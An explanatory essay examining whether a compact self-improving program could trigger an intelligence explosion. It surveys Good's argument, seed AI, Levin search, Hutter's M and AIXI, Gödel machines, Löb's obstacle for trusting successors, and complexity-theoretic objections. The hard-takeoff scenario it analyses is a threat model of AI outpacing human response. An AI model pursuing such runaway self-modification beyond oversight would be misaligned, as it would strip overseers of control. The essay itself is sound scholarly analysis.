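# Could a short self-improving program set off an intelligence explosion, and who must prove it?

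## What is the claim, and how did the dispute begin?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway increase in machine ability, caused by machines that design better machines. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, coined the term in the 1960s. By the 2000s a more specific version had a small following, much of it around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In this version, a few people with modest computers might write a program that rewrites its own code and, within months or even days, far exceeds human ability. Critics replied that nobody had shown this was possible, and that the burden of proof lay with a group asking for donations to prepare for it. Supporters answered that nobody had shown it to be impossible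 either.

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

Good tried out his ideas in talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The text appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, which some catalogues date to 1965 and others to 1966.

Good (1966), in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would outdo every human designer and could design machines better than itself. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

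Much of this follows from the definition. Suppose M1 is ultraintelligent and is also the best machine that people can design. Because M1 designs better than people do, it can design a machine better than itself, M2. But later gains may shrink. If each new machine adds half the improvement that the previous one added, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every machine is better than its predecessor, yet the total gain never reaches 2. Good's definition allows this case, in which there is no explosion. He also needed to assume that the gains do not shrink too quickly and that each round of improvement is fast enough, since progress would hardly be explosive if each round took thirty years.

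Good did not expect the first ultraintelligent machine to be a short program. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He offered a "subassembly theory" of how the brain physically holds meaning and memory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work together as assemblies. He declined to speculate about later machines, asking in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

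Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described a similar idea in terms of software. In a passage that Yampolskiy (2015) sets beside Good's, Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once people had written programs with a real capacity to improve themselves. The machine would improve its model of itself along with everything else. Minsky's machine works on itself instead of designing a successor as Good's does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, developed Minsky's version of the idea under the name "seed AI".

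A seed AI is one that can "understand and rewrite its own source code", as Yudkowsky explained in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, the notice of an early design paper. Yudkowsky (2001) then included the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long proposal for building an AI with benevolent goals. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, adds that the program rewrites itself without human help, probably begins with very little intelligence, and over many rounds reaches human level and perhaps passes it.

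That low starting point makes the seed AI a bolder idea than Good's. His argument begins with a machine that already outdoes everyone at every intellectual task, so it doesn't explain how a weak program could get that far. A seed that is worse at design than its programmers has to become better than them without their help, and Good's syllogism applies only once it has caught up.

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, or builds a successor that is better at making them. An intelligence explosion is one possible result. A hard takeoff, or "foom", is an explosion that takes hours to months, too fast for society to respond. The term "foom" caught on through a 2008 online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

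The term "intelligence explosion" is used inconsistently. EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* defines it as "rapid", but people who accept the idea disagree about the pace. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 article from a technology think tank defending Good, quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg on a workshop where some participants expected self-improvement to outpace society and leave one winner. Others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. Sandberg was struck by how confident some of the participants were.

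### The short-program thesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) described the classic scenario, which people commonly discussed a decade or two earlier. A small team's system would go from "unimpressive" to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months through recursive self-improvement. It would use very little computing power, like a "brain in a box in a basement".

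The claim at issue here, the short-program thesis, is narrower still. It holds that a compact algorithm, reasoning mathematically with little outside data or experiment, is enough for an intelligence explosion. Byrnes's scenario allows a basement machine to spend its first week reading the whole internet, but the short-program thesis rules this out because the machine must learn most of what it knows by deduction, including deduction about its own code. A compact algorithm that takes off only after someone gives it a civilisation's records or a laboratory would not support the thesis, and would be less startling.

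Part of the thesis's appeal comes from physics. Maxwell's equations take only a few lines and cover all of classical electromagnetism. If intelligence has a formula like that, somebody might find it and then only need to run it for long enough. But a seed AI need not be short in this sense. In his own early design work, Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a complex system of many specialised, interdependent processes. So a person can believe in seed AI and reject the short-program thesis.

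The thesis is also easy to confuse with the weaker and now much more common claim that AI will speed up AI research in large laboratories. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover everything from humans doing nearly all of the research to AI doing all of it. In this sense, some recursive self-improvement is already under way, because AI increasingly helps with AI research. Ord asks under what conditions this loop might produce an explosion.

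The laboratory loop needs data centres, experiments, purchased chips and a large staff, while the short program is supposed to do without nearly all of these. Evidence about one claim is therefore a poor guide to the other. If AI tools double the pace of a laboratory with a hundred thousand processors, that lends very little support to the short program, which is not supposed to need the processors. Likewise, refuting the short program does not weaken the case for the laboratory loop. People noticed the difference early. In 2010 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the institute, asked it for evidence in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, and one commenter there contrasted "a few guys in a basement" with an AI Manhattan Project.

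### The "logic bomb"

A small program that sits harmlessly on a disk until someone starts it, and then improves itself at a runaway pace, can be compared to a logic bomb. In computer security, the term has nothing to do with self-improvement. NIST's *logic bomb*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, defines it as code that someone deliberately inserts into a software system to "set off a malicious function when specified conditions are met". The condition can be almost anything. TechTarget's *logic bomb* gives a particular date and the deletion of an employee's record as examples, and describes damage ranging from corrupted data to wiped hard drives.

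The phrase "logic bomb" correctly suggests that the program in the short-program thesis would be small and its effects sudden, and "logic" happens to suit a program that works by mathematical reasoning. But the phrase is misleading about where the program's power would come from. Someone who writes a real logic bomb includes the destructive code in advance, such as code that wipes a disk. A runaway program would have to acquire abilities that nobody wrote into it, and whether it could is disputed. Its author also wouldn't need to intend any harm.

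The phrase has no clear author in this debate. A natural place to look is "The Singularity", a 2011 essay by Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for the idea of smart contracts. (The Singularity is a loose name for the point at which machine intelligence makes the future unrecognisable.) Szabo accepted that computers help to make better computers, as they had since the first compilers and circuit-design software, but he denied that this leads to runaway growth. He argued that growth that looks exponential for a time flattens into an S-curve. He also argued that learning programs can discover things about the world only as far as they have an accurate simulation of it to learn from, and that they lack one for most of the world. This second objection applies directly to the idea of a program that needs little outside data.

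The phrase "logic bomb" is best read as a loose image rather than anyone's stated theory. It does not appear in the essay, in the long argument in its comments, or in *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a 2012 LessWrong thread in which Szabo defended his position at length. The nearest thing to it is Szabo's remark that the real threat is malware specialised in breaking security, which he meant as an alternative to the runaway program.

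### Five claims that are easy to mix up

"Could a short program do this?" can mean at least five things, each stronger than the one before:

1. It is logically possible: the description of the program contains no contradiction.
2. It is physically possible: a real machine, with finite matter, energy and time, could run the program to the point of explosion.
3. It is affordable: people could both find the program and run it, with resources that somebody has.
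4. It is likely: it will probably happen at some point.
5. It is likely soon: it will probably happen within years or a few decades.

The gaps between the rungs of this ladder can be enormous. A procedure that finds the best 1,000-bit program by testing every candidate is logically consistent, but it would have to test 2^1000 candidates, or roughly 10^301. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no machine will ever finish the job. The gap between the second rung and the third is the difficulty of discovery, since an excellent short program might run easily on a laptop and still take centuries to find.

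Support for a stronger claim also supports the weaker ones, but not the reverse, because anything likely to happen soon must also be possible and achievable with the resources available. An objection to a weaker claim also counts against the stronger ones. A contradiction in the description would therefore refute all five claims, while a good reason to think the event unlikely would not show that it is impossible.

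Kruel came close to this in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, where he broke the case for supporting SIAI into premises that must all be true. His first premise is that fast recursive self-improvement is "logically possible", but he begins discussing it with Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians almost four hundred years to prove. That is a good reason to suspect that important discoveries come slowly and with great effort, but it has no bearing on whether the idea of fast self-improvement contradicts itself. The doubt therefore belongs on the third rung rather than the first, where he put it.

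In the 2012 thread, Szabo argued that specialised algorithms generally outperform general ones, so any general AI would arrive in a world where specialised software already did everything better. A commenter asked whether general AI might come first, say as a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann running at ten times human speed, while people still did many jobs. Szabo repeated his forecast that by the time anyone built such a thing, it would be far inferior to the existing algorithms at any particular task. The commenter asked how confident he was, and whether he had a reason to think the early arrival "can't be true". Szabo answered that he was far more confident in his own view than in the opposing one, but that this was far from saying he was highly confident.

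Both of them could be right, because the commenter was defending a possibility and Szabo was comparing likelihoods. Szabo had not proved that general AI could not come first, and the commenter had given no evidence that it would, but neither needed to for his argument to hold. They spent much less time on what they did disagree about, which was how probable an early general AI is and how small a probability deserves attention.

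### Timeline

- 1965: Good publishes his argument for an intelligence explosion.
- 2001: Yudkowsky builds a plan for benevolent AI around the seed AI.
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate hard takeoff online.
- 2009 to 2012: LessWrong readers argue over EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Kruel and Szabo challenge SIAI's case.
- 2017: DeepMind's AlphaZero learns superhuman chess from the rules and self-play, which answers a question in *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* about why no program had taught itself the game that way.
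- 2025 to 2026: Byrnes returns to the small-team scenario, and Ord works out the mathematics of AI that helps to build AI.

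## Can a short program become powerful through mathematics alone?

Computer scientists have described several short programs that would each solve any problem in a very broad class if run for long enough. These programs are the best evidence for the short-program thesis, since each fits on a page or two and includes no library of facts. They are also extremely slow, and the dispute is over whether that slowness is specific to them or would affect any program that starts with so little knowledge.

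### Trying every program

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published the simplest of them in 1973. Levin search works on problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. The user supplies the number and a checking procedure. Levin search then runs every possible program in parallel, checks each program's output, and stops at the first correct answer.

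There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal time. A program l bits long gets a fraction 2^−l of the total, so each extra bit halves its share. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an even simpler schedule. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

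Suppose some l-bit program solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check its answer. Levin search gives that program one step in every 2^l, so the search finishes within about 2^l × t steps, and nobody needs to know in advance which program it is. Because 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, theorists can call Levin search as fast as the best algorithm, up to a constant factor.

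The constant is enormous, though. For a 100-bit program, about as long as a twelve-letter word, it is 2^100, or roughly 10^30. If the program needs a million steps, Levin search may need 10^36, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 40 billion years. A 60-bit program with the same running time would take less than two weeks. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical slowdown far above 10^1000. A program of about 400 characters is long enough to produce a slowdown of 10^1000.

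These lengths depend on the programming language. If the language has a one-word command for something useful, programs that use it are short and Levin search reaches them early. Researchers have solved some hard machine-learning problems this way, and Hutter remarks that the method works "when handled with care". But a designer who chooses a convenient language is supplying knowledge, and the more knowledge the designer supplies, the less the search contributes to the result.

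Levin search also needs that quick check, and there isn't one for whether an AI design is better. Schmidhuber points out that if an agent's score is its total reward over a lifetime, testing one candidate takes the whole lifetime, leaving no time to test another.

### Trying every proof

Marcus Hutter's algorithm, which he calls M, replaces the checking with proof. The user gives M a formal specification of a problem, or a slow program that solves it, together with an input x. M then does three things at once:

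- With 10% of its time, it lists every proof in a formal system. It keeps those which show that some program p solves the problem and always finishes within a time bound t.
- With another 10%, it calculates what those time bounds come to for the input x.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs whichever program has the best bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, doubling until one finishes.

Hutter proves that, for every program p whose correctness and time bound have a proof,

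time taken by M ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

The doubling wastes at most a factor of 4, and running on only 80% of the machine raises this to 5. Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n^3 steps, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes a multiple of n^2.81. If someone gives M only the schoolbook method, on large enough matrices it will take at most five times as long as Strassen's method, because it will have found that method and a proof that it works.

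M beats the schoolbook method only on matrices too large for anyone to store, because the constants in its running time are enormous. The constant c, which covers the time M spends reaching the right proof, is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L^2, where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would be much shorter than any real proof that a matrix program is correct, yet c would already exceed 10^300 steps. The other constant, d, is 40 × 2^(length of p + length of t), which is also impractically large for programs of ordinary size.

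Hutter writes that c "somewhat spoils the practical applicability" of M, which is an understatement, and he offers the result partly as a warning about O() notation, which leaves out constants. That warning is still useful when reading *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017), which combines the two methods and gives a running time of O(L^2) × t(x), with no exponential factor. If the hidden constant were the same for every proof, this algorithm would find proofs almost as easily as one can check them, and would settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Presumably the O() hides an exponential factor.

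There are some ways to reduce the computation. M can store its proofs, so that it incurs c only once for each problem. Hutter also suggests replacing brute enumeration with a cleverer theorem prover. This would surely help, since provers that have learned from human mathematics find proofs that enumeration would never reach. But such a prover is not short, and it depends on outside data.

Hutter says his theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems, and speeding up M would not remove this further limit. "Become more intelligent" is such a problem until somebody defines intelligence formally.

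### An ideal agent and its price

Hutter had a definition to offer. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out AIXI, an ideal agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses an action at each step. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world it is in, and gives simpler ones more weight. In one standard form, its rule is to follow the policy π that maximises

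Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν

K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of π in ν. The agent ignores environments that conflict with what it has observed, and the simplest of those that remain dominate its choices. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the rule in fewer symbols, as the policy with the highest value under a "universal mixture", and extends it to goals other than reward.

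The equation that defines AIXI is something like a Maxwell's equation for intelligence, and it fits on one line. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. This is partly true by definition, because the usual formal measure of machine intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, averages an agent's reward over the same environments, and with the same kind of weights, that AIXI's definition uses. AIXI therefore gets the top score automatically, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. How well AIXI performs also depends a good deal on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would always come to act optimally in its actual environment, but this turned out to be false for badly chosen weights. For instance, if the weights favour worlds in which any departure from routine brings permanent punishment,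 the agent may never experiment enough to learn that its own world is less harsh.

No program can compute AIXI. It would have to determine which of infinitely many programs reproduce the observations so far, and some of those programs run forever without printing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them.

Hutter therefore defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per action. Before it acts, it searches all proofs up to length L and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their future reward. At each step, it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. According to Schmidhuber, AIXItl needs about L × 2^L steps to set up and then t × 2^l for every action.

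Hutter shows that AIXItl is more intelligent, in his formal sense, than any other agent within the limits t and l. But AIXItl itself exceeds t steps, and if l is 100, it takes up to 10^30 times as long per action as each rival it beats. Every bit added to l doubles the work, which is why *From AGI to ASI* calls brute-force versions more interesting in theory than in practice, since their computing needs grow very rapidly for linear gains. Practical descendants give up most of the generality. One of them, MC-AIXI (2011), replaces the class of all programs with a family of models that predict from recent history, and plans by random sampling, according to *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026).

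AIXI supports the short-program thesis less than its one-line formula suggests, for two reasons. First, it learns about the world from observations, so it shows what a short program could do with experience but little about what one could do by deduction alone. Second, it never improves itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it doesn't need to reason about its own parts. AIXI, one such model, has no code to rewrite and cannot represent the destruction of the computer that runs it.

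### A program that rewrites itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the closest match to the seed AI in the thesis. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher contains axioms about the hardware, the resources each operation uses, the environment, the goal (a utility function u) and the machine's own initial code. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, and programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

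While the problem solver gets on with its work, the searcher tests "proof techniques", small programs that write proofs. It shares time among them as Levin search does, with more for the shorter ones. A proof technique may also propose a replacement for any or all of the machine's code. The machine installs the replacement only after it has proved that

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

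The new code can change the problem solver, the searcher or the axioms. It can also change the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of continuing to search, includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. If a rewrite would double the machine's speed but rule out a tenfold gain that the searcher would have found a minute later, the inequality is false, and a machine with sound axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem builds on this idea. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for an alternative, so the machine can't trap itself by taking the first small gain. The same argument covers improvements to how the machine improves itself, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for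 all the later rewrites it affects.

Some of these proofs could be easy. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for the rest of a long lifetime, which plainly saves more time than the change takes. A more ambitious proof might show that a machine that will last 100 years should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

But the theorem applies only to rewrites that happen. A Gödel machine that searches for a billion years and finds nothing satisfies it perfectly. The optimality is also relative to the axioms, so if these describe the environment wrongly, a provably good rewrite can be a bad one. (Consistent axioms can still be false.)

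The slowdown of the Gödel machine's initial proof searcher is exponential in the length of the proof technique it needs. This improves on Hutter's M, whose slowdown is exponential in the length of the proof itself, because a short technique can generate a long proof. Schmidhuber's main claim for his design is that Levin's and Hutter's methods keep their huge constants permanently, while a Gödel machine can prove that a faster searcher would be better and then install it. This is recursive self-improvement in the full sense. But the machine has to find the first such proof with its original searcher, so the original constant still slows that search. Schmidhuber proposes shortening the wait by adding useful theorems to the initial axioms, but he leaves open which ones.

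He also doesn't worry about improvements that have no proof, because if a machine can't prove that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong about engineering, where people constantly adopt changes that worked when they tried them, even though they can't prove that the changes are improvements. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the proofs with tests of this kind.

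### Trusting a successor

Relying on proof creates a more specific problem when a program is to replace itself with a smarter one. Suppose that program A acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and that it could build B, a better reasoner that also acts on proofs in T. A can't work out all of B's future proofs in advance, since if it could, it would have little need for B. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action B proves safe is in fact safe. That guarantee is a case of the principle "if T proves P, then P is true".

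In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this principle for a statement P only if T can already prove P itself. So A can't endorse B's reasoning in general, only the conclusions that A could reach without B. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

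Hutter, who designed M, credits the Dutch computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas with noticing that M cannot be proved correct within the formal system it searches, because such a proof would establish the system's consistency. M would therefore never add itself to its list of approved programs.

A can avoid this problem by using stronger mathematics than B. If A's system includes the axiom that everything B's system proves is true, then A can approve B. B can approve a successor C only if C's system is weaker still. A program that starts with a stack of ten such axioms can make ten rewrites of this sort, each with a weaker system than the last, and then must stop.

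The obstacle does not block every rewrite. A can often show that new code gives the same outputs as the old code, but sooner, without making any claim about whether T is sound. The obstacle arises when a successor is better because it will reach conclusions A can't foresee, and an intelligence explosion needs successors of this kind.

MIRI took up the problem under the name "tiling agents", meaning agents that approve successors like themselves, so that the design repeats as tiles do on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 LessWrong post, announced a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on the subject. The post also explains why they cared about proof at all. If each rewrite carries an independent risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, then a program that rewrites itself a million times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through. A chain of proofs is as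 reliable as its axioms, however long it gets. (Proof isn't the only way out. If the risk falls fast enough, say from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 1.2%.)

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways for a purely logical agent to avoid the Löb obstacle, and they extended the formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. For agents that reason with probabilities, they had only a "very crude extension", and they left open how such an agent should decide whether to modify itself. The post concedes that this is very far from how a realistic AI would work. It defends the work by analogy with chess, arguing that a recipe for perfect play with infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but that someone who can't even give the recipe has no hope of building Deep Blue.

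Later work considered agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from the researcher Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löb obstacle does not apply to such agents. Its simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, and assumes that only outward behaviour affects the outcome. Then for every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this "not very satisfying" because one big calculation settles everything in advance and no part of the agent ever has to trust another. They present their results as sketches, with "a long way to go" before the work can give practical advice.

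These theorems give conditions under which an agent would leave its goals and safeguards unchanged. That matters for safety, but the theorems don't make anything more capable. Their assumption that only outward behaviour counts even removes the most obvious reason for a seed AI to rewrite itself, which is to think faster.

### Can a program create information?

A different objection is that you can't get more out of a program than its programmers put in. A precise version of this is true. The algorithmic information in a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program with no input prints a string, the string's complexity is at most the length of that program plus a small constant. Letting the program rewrite itself makes almost no difference, because the original code and the number T are enough to reproduce its exact state after T steps,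 and writing down T takes only about log2(T) bits.

Suppose a seed AI of a million bits (125 kilobytes) runs without input for 10^30 steps. However many times it rewrites itself, it ends with at most about 1,000,100 bits of algorithmic information, about 100 more than the original million, give or take a little for bookkeeping.

This need not refute the thesis, because algorithmic information measures the length of a description and ignores the work of computing what follows from it. The rules of chess take about a page. Together with a short search program, they determine the best move in every position, so the complete table of perfect play contains hardly more algorithmic information than the rules, yet nobody has been able to compute it. The usual axioms of set theory also fit on a page, and almost all of published mathematics follows from them. A mathematician who proves a theorem from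 those axioms adds almost no algorithmic information, which suggests that it is the wrong measure of what mathematicians do.

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that fits better, called logical depth. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest descriptions take to produce it. A million coin tosses contain a lot of information but have almost no depth, because their shortest description is roughly a list of the results, which only needs to be copied out. A million zeros have little of either. The table of perfect chess play contains little information but is probably very deep. Intelligence looks, at least in part, more like the chess table than the coin tosses. AlphaZero's superhuman chess is an example, since the rules it began with already determined which moves were good.

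A theorem of Hutter's supports the same conclusion. For any formally specified problem, there is a single program whose length is within a constant of the shortest provably correct one and which also has M's near-optimal speed guarantee. Long, intricate programs are therefore never necessary for asymptotic speed, so long as only provable speed counts. The proof is simple. Take the shortest provably correct program, however slow, and give it to M, which adds only a fixed number of instructions. M still generates the long program, but does so while running, and the time this takes is included in c.

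Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", under which no simple process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones. The information objection fails as a limit on what a short program could eventually produce, but the program would need a lot of computing time to produce anything deep.

The objection does apply to some facts about the world. A program can't deduce the combination of a particular safe, the layout of a city or the sequence of a virus unless its code or input determines it. If N bits about the world are truly unpredictable from the program, it must take in at least N bits to know them. This gives some mathematical support to Szabo's complaint that learning programs lack an accurate simulation of most of the world. It also suggests that deduction might go furthest in mathematics, in games and in making software faster, where the rules are fully known. The thesis does allow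 a little outside data, and none of these theorems establishes how much a program would need before it could outdo people in general.

### How far up the ladder?

All of this is enough to support the claim that it is logically possible for a short program to set off an intelligence explosion. On an imaginary computer that was fast enough, Levin search would outdo every human mathematician at finding proofs in an afternoon, and a Gödel machine could rewrite itself without contradiction.

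These results don't establish that an intelligence explosion is physically possible. All the guarantees have the same form: if there is a good program p, the search will find it, or something nearly as good, after a delay exponential in the length of p or of a proof about it. The delay arises because p is not known in advance. Someone who already had a short, fast program for general intelligence would just run it, but the theorems provide no evidence for or against the existence of such a program. The figure 2^l × t is an upper bound on the time that Levin search needs. To show that no short program could manage an intelligence explosion on a real machine, a critic would need a lower bound on the time that every program needs.

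## Do the limits of computation rule it out?

Computer scientists have proved many limits that hold for every program, and critics of the intelligence explosion have cited the most famous ones. But each limit concerns a precisely defined task, and critics have had difficulty showing that an AI must perform that task to improve itself.

### What no program can decide

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved it unsolvable. The usual proof starts by assuming that some program H solves it. Someone could then write another program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H can exist. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning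 any property that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can pick out exactly those programs that print only prime numbers.

Yampolskiy argues from Rice's theorem that a seed AI searching all possible programs for a better version of itself could not reliably evaluate its candidates, because no test can recognise high intelligence in an arbitrary program. He accepts that the problem does not arise for programs that the AI designs for a specific purpose. Even a blind search can use an incomplete test, because it can discard the candidates it can't assess, as a Gödel machine does with rewrites that it can't prove useful. The theorem also doesn't cover tests with a time limit. You can find out whether a program wins 90 of 100 given chess games using at most a million steps per move by running it.

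An ordinary computer can't create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. From this, the logician Selmer Bringsjord concluded that a series of AIs starting with an ordinary computer could never reach far-superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to commentators, the philosopher David Chalmers answers that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. If human brains do only what ordinary computers could do, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, and that class may also include machines far more intelligent than Einstein. If brains do something more, some natural process makes that possible, and engineers might build it into a machine.

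### McDermott's theorem

P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same. For example, a program can easily check that a route visits every city on a list and is shorter than 10,000 kilometres, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds such a route when one exists. This travelling-salesman problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

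Most theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026. That month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the P versus NP question still needs new mathematical methods, according to the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

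Chalmers argued in 2010 that AI would go on to surpass people if its makers produced it by an "extendible method", one that they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, replied (2012) with a theorem that no such method exists unless P = NP.

The theorem depends on McDermott's definition of "extendible". He requires each round of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every case of an NP-complete problem up to a size that grows with the number of rounds. Suppose that after k rounds the program can solve every travelling-salesman problem with k cities, and that each round takes little computing time. Then anyone with a 1,000-city problem could run 1,000 rounds and give the problem to the resulting program. The total computing time would grow only as a power of the number of cities, so this would be a polynomial-time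 method for an NP-complete problem, and P would equal NP. If P ≠ NP, no method can be extendible in this sense.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both at SIAI, agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but rejected the definition. They understood an intelligence explosion to require only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. People can't solve every 1,000-city problem in polynomial time either, so a machine could vastly outperform them without that ability. Muehlhauser sent this reply to McDermott, who said he agreed with it.

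Another of McDermott's objections was that total improvement approaches a limit if the gains shrink exponentially, as when each machine adds half the improvement of the one before. Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude this, because each machine in his series must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount δ. This meets the formal objection but leaves open whether such a series exists. To argue that it does, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He says the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

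McDermott also doubted that any method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that he uses extendible methods only for the first step, from human-level AI to something slightly better, where a small extension is enough. He admits he has no conclusive argument that far-superhuman intelligence is possible, but says that speed and numbers might be enough even if human brains were close to the best possible algorithm. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which would make it about 160 million times as fast as hundreds of geniuses working together. P ≠ NP does not exclude such a being. It would presumably need a great deal of hardware, though, so the example fits a large laboratory better than a short program.

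### The forum version

A looser argument of the same kind circulated on LessWrong, where Kruel quoted it with approval. The argument is that a self-improving AI is an optimisation algorithm that takes itself as input and outputs one that is better by some multiple, that this task is "surely" at least NP-complete, and that no machine can do exponential work in polynomial time.

The last step is correct, because theorists proved in 1965 that some problems require exponential time whether or not P equals NP. The mistake is in "surely", since nobody has shown that finding a better algorithm of this kind is NP-complete. Finding an improvement can be much easier than finding the best possible version, and programmers often double a program's speed without knowing what the fastest version would look like.

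NP-completeness describes how the work grows as cases get larger, across an infinite family of them, but a seed AI improving itself has only one program to work on. Knowing a problem's complexity class is not enough to predict how many steps a single case will take.

The same comment contains a more modest prediction, that each improvement would be difficult and require a lot of energy and matter. This may well be true, but it is a prediction about returns to research, and complexity classes can't show whether it is right.

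### Does a hard problem limit the advantage of being clever?

A better version of the complexity argument does not require AI to solve every hard problem. The writer Gwern Branwen reconstructs it in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and disputes almost every step. According to this argument, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best agent can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals. The best agent would therefore earn only slightly greater rewards, and these would make little difference over time.

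One of his replies is that an approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, although the largest problem he cites as solved exactly has 85,900 cities. Approximation works well for planning deliveries, but not for every problem. If the distances between cities can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within a thousand times the shortest length, unless P = NP. A program that has to prove its rewrites also can't use an almost correct proof.

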